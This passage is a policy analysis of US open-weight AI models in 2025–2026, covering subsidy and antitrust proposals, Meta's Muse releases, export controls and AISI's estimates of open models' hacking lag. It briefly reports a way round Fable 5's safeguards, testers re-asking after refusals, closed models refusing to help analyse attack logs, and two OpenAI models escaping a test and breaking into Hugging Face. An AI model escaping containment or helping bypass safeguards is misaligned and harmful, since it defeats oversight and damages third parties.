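The proposals of autumn 2026 came after much stronger Chinese releases, and they deal with safety more directly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) called on the government to make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if someone can make it to a set standard. Donors have used such commitments to encourage vaccine production for poor countries. Officials would publish performance and safety criteria and pay American developers who delivered open-weight models that met them. The government would take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thought the commitment would have to be tens of billions of dollars, at least twenty times Lambert's highest estimate, though he wanted models at the frontier.

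He also suggested that federal agencies that benefit from running and adapting their own models should prefer secure American open-weight models over closed ones, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. He said closed-model laboratories should consider selling distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could lawfully train on the outputs of the best closed models.

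Hedlin's reasons were mostly about safety. The United States has a large share of the world's safety researchers and, by one estimate he cited, 75% of its computing capacity. It could therefore develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models and build in safeguards that users cannot easily strip out, then spread those methods by releasing models that use them. He also thought the United States and China could agree on rules more easily if both had frontier open models to regulate. Otherwise, an American proposal might look like a pretext for holding back Chinese companies.

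The technical part of this is more a hope than a plan. OpenAI had tried to limit gpt-oss's biology knowledge by cutting its training data, with little effect. Safety criteria won't mean much unless someone finds a better method.

### The Manhattan Institute's antitrust bargain

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, wants to promote open models without subsidizing them. Its October 2026 proposal, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, would offer AI companies antitrust protection in exchange for releasing open weights. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law, even if they do so for safety. The leading AI companies have asked Congress for protection so that they can cooperate on security, including against Chinese theft and distillation. Under the proposal, any company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight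 versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The schedule is the most original part. American releases have been voluntary and irregular, so a developer who builds on gpt-oss doesn't know whether it will have a successor. With regular releases, competing hosts would also push prices down towards the cost of computing, as they already do for Chinese models. The companies releasing the models would pay for the training and lose some sales.

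In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) had suggested a compulsory version on a smaller scale. The law would require large laboratories to release small "analog" models, distilled from their biggest closed models and trained in a similar way, so that outsiders could study safety on a realistic stand-in.

The institute's bargain works only if companies badly want the legal protection, and it isn't clear that they need it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors to debate whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. If it can, a company has little reason to give up weights for an exemption. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argued instead that uncertainty about the law could deter legitimate cooperation, and supported a bill to remove that uncertainty.

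The political prospects are poor as well. Companies had sought an exemption broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown in development. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the other side of politics, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Requiring companies to publish weights might ease some of that suspicion, because a company trying to shut out competitors would not want to give them a free model every year.

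It is also awkward to ask companies to publish models in return for help in stopping people from copying them. The institute gives fear of distillation as one reason companies don't open even their older models. A company could limit the damage by publishing models well behind its best, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but "capable" would then need a definition strict enough that a reluctant company couldn't meet it with a weak model.

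### Dependence on foreign weights

Sceptics can fairly question whether a downloaded model poses a supply risk. If relations with China collapsed, an American company running R1 on its own servers would still have the model and a licence to modify it. Customers of a closed model have less security. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, pointed out that many foreign governments see American AI as a service whose terms Washington can change at any time. Stanford HAI noted that a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its models fully offline in 2026.

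The stronger concern is about access to future models. Lambert observed in 2025 that companies building products on Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek were counting on those models to improve. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, by choice or on Beijing's orders, their users would be left with models that quickly became outdated. Beijing's draft export controls have made this more plausible.

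How much that would hurt depends on how hard it is to switch models, and Lambert and Brand's own figures suggest that switching is easy for many users. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, while Xiaomi's rose from zero to 27.2% within about a month of releasing one model. Switching would be much harder for a company that has fine-tuned a model on its own data and tested it for a regulator. It also requires an alternative, and if every strong one is Chinese, a single decision in Beijing could affect them all. An American model would remove most of this risk if it were good enough to switch to, even if it weren't the best in the world.

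### Public money and private releases

By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM had all released open-weight models without a government programme to pay for them. Nvidia has a commercial motive. Lambert writes in *Interconnects* that it wants to avoid relying on a few huge customers who might design their own chips, and that open models create more customers. A subsidy could easily pay such companies to release models they would have released anyway.

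Others doubt that the releases will last. In early 2026, Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that most companies open their models out of "hope, principle, or generosity" and that very few have a real financial reason to do so. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* called open weights "very problematic for making money". Hedlin cited reports that American open-weight startups were struggling to raise capital because investors do not see how a free model pays them back.

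Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different models. Companies readily give away small models, and give away large ones when it suits them. They rarely publish training data, and none of them promises to keep releasing models. Public money is least likely to be wasted on what companies do not reliably provide. Hedlin's commitment would need criteria that the next planned release from a company like Nvidia did not already meet. Otherwise, it would pay a very large sum for a model the company was going to release anyway.

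Some opponents deny that the government needs to respond at all. ATOM compared cheap Chinese models to the subsidised exports with which China has undercut American manufacturers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answered a similar complaint by arguing that customers who switch to a cheaper model have decided the expensive one is not worth the price. (If giving away a subsidised model is dumping, an American programme to do the same would be dumping too.) Brookings saw the greatest danger to American leadership in AI in policies that impede open-weight developers at home, which would cost nothing to avoid.

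### Misuse of a subsidised model

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer revoke access, improve the safeguards or prevent misuse, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A government that pays for a release would share responsibility for the result.

The usual answer is that American open models would add little marginal risk. The Wilson Center argued, much as NTIA had in 2024, that foreign open models will remain available whatever Washington does to American developers, and that the real obstacles to a biological or chemical weapon are physical. This answer is strong for Lambert's original goal, because a model that reaches the level of 2025 in 2027 would give an attacker little that better Chinese models had not already provided. Publishing the data and code as well would make it easier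 to retrain the model without its safeguards, but anyone with the budget to do that could fine-tune a stronger model instead.

The argument that the danger is already out there works much less well for a programme that aims to lead, and it gets weaker as the programme nears that aim. If an American open model is clearly better than every other, no comparable open release exists. As Hedlin noted, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A programme that closed that gap would give attackers those abilities months earlier, though it would also give them to defenders, who might use them to fix security flaws.

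Hedlin and the Manhattan Institute both address this by requiring a test before payment or before release, which Lambert did not. Neither says what should stop a company from publishing a model that fails. Under Hedlin's scheme, the developer would lose the payment after spending heavily on training, and might release the model anyway to win users. An essay in Tech Policy Press argued that safety reviews are ineffective without a ban on models that fail them, and rejected the common view that such a ban would be unenforceable. A government deciding whether to fund a model can more simply make the money conditional on testing the weights while they are still private.

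### Influence as well as security

Much of this argument is about how Chinese models might harm American users. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted policymakers to look beyond that risk. Their RAND Corporation paper, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, treats national security as one dimension of a wider competition to shape the AI that the rest of the world uses. The American and Chinese governments had both called for open models in their national AI plans. Daniels and Dohmen recommended stronger support for American open models, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for companies to choose permissive licences.

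Daniels had already described R1 and Kimi K2 in War on the Rocks as an overlooked form of Chinese soft power. These free models appeal to other countries because a ministry can adapt one to a local language and run it domestically without anyone's permission. Just Security published a similar argument that the United States should focus less on restricting the spread of AI and more on remaining the platform on which others build.

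It is hard to say how much influence a model's maker gets. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government narratives more often than American models do, which is a direct form of influence, but Perplexity removed much of R1's censorship within weeks. Standards and habits may matter more. A developer who has spent two years building on Qwen knows its quirks and has tools that fit it, and will probably try the next Qwen first. Lambert and Brand's count of derived models is a closer measure of this than downloads, because someone had to work on each derived model.

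A single enormous model is probably the wrong starting point if the aim is influence. Most downloads are of models small enough to run on a laptop or a single chip, and Qwen leads because it offers dozens of them in every size under simple licences. American companies could match some of that by changing their licences, which would cost far less than 10,000 chips.

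## Which American developers released weights and which withheld them

Between early 2025 and December 2026, American companies released the weights of many small models that could run on a laptop or a single chip. They released large models less often, and a company with a better model to sell nearly always kept that one closed.

The table covers the main American developers except OpenAI. OpenAI's gpt-oss was roughly as capable as a model the company was about to replace. Sizes are total weights in billions (B).

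| Developer | Date | Open-weight model | Licence | Distance from the developer's best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (109B) and Maverick (400B) | Meta's Llama 4 licence | Nothing better on sale, but Meta held back the larger Behemoth |
| Meta | August 2026 | Muse Glimmer (30B) | Apache 2.0 | Far below Muse Spark, which generated its training data |
| Meta | October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (816B) | Muse Model License | Behind Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder |
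| Google | March 2025 | Gemma 3 (up to 27B) | Google's own terms | About level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a generation behind |
| Google | April 2026 | Gemma 4 (up to 31B) | Apache 2.0 | Far below the Gemini 3 models |
| Nvidia | April 2025 | Llama Nemotron Ultra (253B) | Nvidia's and Meta's licences | No stronger closed language model |
| Nvidia | From December 2025 | Nemotron 3, including Super (120B) | Nvidia's own open licence | No stronger closed language model |
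| Microsoft | April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning (14B) | MIT | Far below the OpenAI models that Microsoft sold |
| xAI | August 2025 | Grok 2.5 | xAI's own licence | Two generations behind Grok 4 |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | November 2025 | Olmo 3 (up to 32B) | Apache 2.0 | No closed models |
| Reflection AI | October 2026 | Beam (announced) | Weights not yet out on 17 October | Beam is its first model |
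| Anthropic | – | None | – | All models closed |

The number of American developers publishing weights rose only a little. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI and Ai2 had all published language models by mid-2024, so their later releases are weak evidence of a response to R1. OpenAI resumed publishing weights, and startups started. One of them, Thinking Machines Lab, launched an open-weight model in July 2026, according to a Reuters story that Hedlin cites. Meta, the leading American publisher of weights in 2024, went sixteen months without publishing the weights of a new general-purpose language model.

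Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged that Muse Spark Open and Beam had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Without them, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and placed it above GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

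But closed models were improving too, and the models American companies released were no closer to their best than before. Nvidia and Ai2 published their strongest language models because they had no better ones to sell, and those models were well short of the frontier. Google, xAI and (from 2026) Meta kept their stronger models closed. Meta had published its best model in 2024. Muse Spark Open was far more capable than any Llama, but by the time Meta released it, at least three of the company's closed models were newer and stronger.

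### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

In January 2025, soon after R1 appeared, The Information reported that Meta had set up "war rooms" to study how DeepSeek had trained its models so cheaply. Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April. They were its first mixture-of-experts models, and each used 17 billion weights per token. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with almost two trillion weights that it was still training and had used to help train the smaller two.

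The launch went badly. Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, but Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation that it did not release. When Arena tested the public version, it came 32nd. Meta never released Behemoth. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

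On 30 July Mark Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", his term for giving everyone a very capable AI of their own. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had said much the same in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible. His commercial doubts were more of a departure from his earlier position. On a call with investors the day the letter came out, he said that some models had become too large for most outsiders to use, and he wondered whether publishing them mainly helped competitors.

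Meta was pulling back from open weights just as the US government and one of Meta's main rivals were moving toward them. The White House had called for leading American open models a week before the letter, and OpenAI released gpt-oss six days after it.

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Meta was working on a model it might keep closed and sell access to. The team was reportedly using outputs from Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen to train it. If so, other companies' open releases were helping Meta build what might be a closed model.

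Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and made it available only through Meta. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described this as a clean break from Llama, which had a middling reception. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would later include open models.

Wang gave a safety reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Wang confirmed Meta had tested the model for biological, chemical and hacking abilities and for the risk of losing control of it. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Wang said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

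That decision affected more than American startups. Chavez and two colleagues at the Center for a New American Security had catalogued government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 36 cases where a project had disclosed its base model, 14 involved Llama, including projects in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Greece. If Meta stayed closed, those projects would need another developer's model to succeed Llama.

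### The partial return

On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for running agents on a personal computer. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported that it needed only one consumer graphics card and that Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is much more permissive than Llama's. Storing each weight in four bits cut the memory needed from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta said Glimmer beat both Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on half of about two dozen tests.

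The same day, Zuckerberg promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model on the market. In an essay, he argued against leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. He opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to be the best in the world. He said this would require Washington to reduce the "additional friction" American laboratories faced over training data (Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*). He also wanted Washington to rethink its policy on distillation.

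On 15 October, Meta released the weights it had promised. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active for each token. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that it is the promised version. By then it was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3, and on 12 October it had launched the stronger Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), these two were available only through its paid developer service and its coding product, Muse Code. Lambert put them close to the leading closed models from OpenAI and Google on standard tests, and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

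### Meta's safety and commercial reasons

Wang's reason for withholding the first Muse Spark's weights was coherent, because Meta could reasonably have judged the same model safe to host but unsafe to publish. A company can host a model whose abilities cross a risk threshold if its safeguards work well enough, but those safeguards do not come with downloaded weights.

Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold weights. In 2024, Zuckerberg had argued that giving Llama away cost Meta no sales because Meta did not sell access to models. Meta began selling access in 2026, when it opened a developer service with Muse Spark 1.1, and it added Muse Code with version 1.2. Any company hosting Meta's weights could then take some of its customers. Seven outside services, including Groq and Together AI, offered Muse Spark Open on the day of the October release.

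The licence shows how Meta dealt with that. Lambert reported that a company with revenue above $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model in a product. Other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of what hosting companies earn. Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users had affected only a few giants, whereas a mid-sized cloud company could easily exceed $20 million a month. Products must also display "Built with Muse", and the terms extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether people can safely use them to train other models. A revenue limit does nothing to prevent misuse, so this part of the licence is commercial. (The licence also includes a list of banned uses, as Llama's did.)

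Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, though it's hard to tell how much protection this provides. Lambert estimated that the training lowered the model's score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index by one point compared with version 1.2. Meta said the model met the thresholds its safety framework requires for release and that it would publish a full evaluation report soon. It didn't say in the announcement whether its testers had tried to remove the new safeguards by fine-tuning, as OpenAI's researchers had done with gpt-oss. In the model card, Meta advises deployers to add their own guardrails, but criminals who deploy the model won't add them.

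Running the model is also fairly easy for its size. Meta said that two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the model, which takes up 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Generating each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes of active weights, which takes 35 milliseconds at the 1.2 terabytes per second Meta gives for the chip. If the machines work one after the other, they can generate at most about 29 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person to use comfortably. OpenAI's researchers had left ease of use out of their estimate of marginal risk. It matters here because someone who downloads the model needs neither a data centre nor a hosting company that might notice what they are doing.

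Three other things changed between April and October. Chinese companies published stronger open models, which reduced the marginal risk of Meta's release. Meta acquired better models to sell, so it had less to lose from the release. Meta's new laboratory also finished its first products. Zuckerberg gave this last reason in August, saying that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. If the laboratory's readiness was the main obstacle, then safety explains less of the sixteen-month gap than Wang's statement suggests.

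Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggested other motives for Meta's return to open weights. The company's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and it wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. Open weights also set it apart from its closed competitors and gave it an argument for government support.

Safety concerns probably affected the form of the release, while commercial ones probably largely determined which model Meta published and when. Meta did the extra safety training, and it plans to give its board authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to *Meta Unveils Muse Glimmer AI Model, Outlines Vision for Open Source Superintelligence*. But it published Muse Spark 1.2 only after it had something better to sell, and under a licence that protects its revenue.

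### How each company earns its money

All these companies faced the same Chinese competition, and much of the difference in what they did follows from what they sell.

Nvidia gains when models are free, and Huxiu's *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the American turn towards open weights, explains why. Whether a developer uses Nemotron, Qwen or DeepSeek, training and running the model takes computing power, and Nvidia sells the chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2026, its data-centre business brought in $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion revenue. If free models raised those sales by 0.1%, Nvidia would take in an extra $194 million a year, about two and a half times what it gave Ai2 in 2025.

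Nvidia has released more than most American companies, publishing much of the training data and many of the recipes for Nemotron 3 along with the weights. In March 2026 it formed a coalition with other organisations to share data, computing and research for models that it would train on its own cloud platform and publish. It also said it would adopt OpenMDW-1.1, a Linux Foundation licence that lets people train, modify and redistribute a model.

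Free models compete with Anthropic, which earns its money by selling access to its own models and has no chip, advertising or cloud business that would gain if people could download them. Huxiu reports a more general commercial argument from Dean Ball of OpenAI, that open models slow AI development by reducing the profits leading companies need to pay for the next generation of models.

Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to keep its current models closed, so its old ones are a slightly better test of its motives. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The oldest are so weak by current standards that Anthropic would lose few sales and add little risk by publishing their weights, but it has kept them private. It may not want to reveal how it builds models, or it may prefer a rule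 without exceptions.

xAI also sells access, but it publishes old models. Grok 2.5 had been its best in 2024 and was two generations out of date when the weights came out in August 2025. The licence forbids using it to train other models. Elon Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and xAI doesn't appear to have met that date. Publishing a retired model costs little and helps Musk's reputation for openness, which is useful to someone suing OpenAI for abandoning its promises.

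Google and Microsoft have more mixed interests. Both rent out computing, so they gain when customers run open models on their clouds, whoever made them. Both offered Muse Spark Open the day it was released. Microsoft also hosted R1, and in April 2025 it published MAI-DS-R1, a version fine-tuned to answer questions the original avoided and to give fewer harmful answers. Neither company has to give away its best model to earn money this way. Google sells access to Gemini and has kept its Gemma models to about 30 billion weights at most. Models of that size attract developers, who can run them on their own machines, but they don't replace Gemini for demanding work. Microsoft's Phi models are even smaller.

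Ai2 depends on grants and donations rather than sales, and its main users are researchers, so it publishes everything needed to study how a model was developed. Its Olmo 3 models, which Interconnects introduced as "fully open", have at most 32 billion weights. Ai2 is the most open developer in the table but has far less computing power than most of the others.

Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including Nvidia, and promised to build an American open model at the frontier. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, called DeepSeek and Qwen a wake-up call, which makes Reflection the clearest case in the table of a company responding to Chinese open models. It planned to publish its weights but keep its training data and methods private, and to earn money from large businesses and governments that build on its models.

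Sunil quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, who described "an insatiable demand for non-Chinese open models". Reflection announced Beam's scores in October 2026, but Meta published the weights of a better model before Reflection had released its own.

Business models explain how much each company was willing to release better than they explain when it changed its policy. OpenAI sells access and still released gpt-oss. Meta made most of its money from advertising throughout, yet it first published its best model, then nothing comparable, and then its second-best line. The changes at Meta were the failure of Llama 4, Zuckerberg's much larger spending on AI, and new income from selling access, which was a smaller part of the business.

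### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang, who had publicly promoted open models, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after 33 years in the job. He left after a two-week scandal, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026), and his departure had nothing to do with Nvidia's policy on open weights. Nvidia named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive while it looked for a permanent one. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said he expected the "product roadmap to continue without interruption".

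The company's announcement mentions neither Nemotron nor open models, which is normal for a notice about a change of leadership. The case for Nemotron rests on chip sales, which did not change when Huang left. Abandoning it would also disappoint the organisations in the coalition. The greater risk is gradual cutbacks. Nemotron earns little directly, and a new chief executive who needed to cut costs could publish smaller models, or publish them less often, without announcing a change of policy. Nvidia would also lose Huang as an advocate in Washington, where it had spent the summer of 2026 arguing against restrictions on open weights.

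## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute in Washington over open weights

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia and other companies campaigned against restrictions on open weights that officials were still discussing. By then, the Trump administration had applied controls only to closed models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

### Controls on closed models, June and July 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack computers, along with a voluntary system for reviewing the strongest models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the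 government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Trump specified that the order did not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model.

The order does not mention open weights. Its wording based coverage on a model's hacking ability, so an open-weight model could qualify as easily as a closed one.

Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power it already had. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive to cut off all foreign nationals from its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

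The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

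The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

By then OpenAI was holding back a model too, because two White House offices had asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. A source told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that the administration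 had approved the launch, but a White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted".

Officials could act this way because Anthropic and OpenAI ran the models themselves. They had no such power over published weights.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

On 16 July, a week after the general release of GPT-5.6, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights, more than four times as many as R1. For each token, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts, or about 104 billion weights according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). It accepts text and images, and can process a million tokens at once.

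Moonshot compared K3 with the leading closed models and with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which had come out in June:

| Test | What it covers | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command-line tasks | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| SWE Marathon | long programming jobs | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
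| GDPval-AA v2 | professional work (rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 | 1600 | 1514 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard academic questions | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | – |

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with "a noticeable gap in user experience". K3 beat both models on two of the eight coding tests Moonshot reported. The models did not all run in the same software, which can affect scores, but K3 scored almost the same on DeepSWE (67.3) in the benchmark's own setup. Fable 5's scores may be slightly low because on some tests the older Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused.

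K3 also did well in Arena's independent blind comparisons, where developers preferred it to every leading American model for building website interfaces and it tied GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. But none of the 35 rows in Moonshot's table measured hacking or help with weapons, the abilities that worried officials most.

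Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, about seven times what DeepSeek had charged for R1. The Decoder put K3's cost per task at about $0.94, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's and half of Opus 4.8's. K3 was therefore a different kind of shock from R1, which had undercut o1's price by more than 95%.

Kimi K3 is also hard to run. Although Moonshot stored the weights in four bits each, the download is 1.56 terabytes, and the company recommended at least 64 AI chips to serve the model efficiently. Someone willing to accept slow answers could use less hardware, since the weights would fit on four of the 512-gigabyte Mac Studios that Meta later suggested for Muse Spark Open.

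K3's licence is stricter than R1's. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared it with Kimi K2's, which was the MIT licence plus a requirement that very large businesses display the model's name. Under K3's licence, any company that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot therefore published the weights but kept a claim on the income of its largest potential hosting competitors.

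Moonshot needed those competitors because, as Krywko reported, it had stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days of the launch for lack of computing power. By 27 July, seven companies were offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price.

### How far open models trailed in hacking

The best measurement available in Washington in July came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how testers found the closed model whose results an open model roughly matched, then counted the months between the two releases.

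One of the two kinds of test they used was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest were suited to a technically minded beginner and the hardest to a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

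The other kind of test used a simulated company network, where a model had to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimated that this would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even at release. AISI gave these results less weight than those from the short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on and the networks had no defenders.

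The open models were much cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. When V4-Pro refused a task, as it sometimes did, they asked again.

Both sides could use the figure of four to seven months, but it had limits. AISI had not yet tested K3, because the weights were not out. Its comparison models also predated April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If the lag held, open models would reach that level between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results could not predict whether they would. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap was probably a little smaller.

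AISI concluded that the lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can run equally good models in private. Shortening the lag from eight months to five cuts that time by more than a third.

### The July letter and Nvidia's alliance

K3's release led to talk of restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should have to meet the same standards as American ones, and officials considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories. There were no detailed safety standards for American models, however. Some officials also reportedly wanted to bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

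On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share a letter opposing such limits. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. The later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

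The signatories argued that open weights let businesses match the model to the job, increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one provider. They asked Washington to expand access to computing and to avoid "premature restrictions". They conceded their opponents' central point, that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that closed models have weaknesses outsiders cannot see.

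Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* lists more than 100 partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceXAI and many security companies. Meta, Google and OpenAI had signed the letter but are not on the list. Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

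Its best evidence came from a break-in two weeks earlier. Between 9 and 13 July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the logs because the material looked like an attack, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) called the break-in a live test of Anthropic's argument that nobody can recall open weights. That description is odd, because the attackers were closed models under their developer's control.

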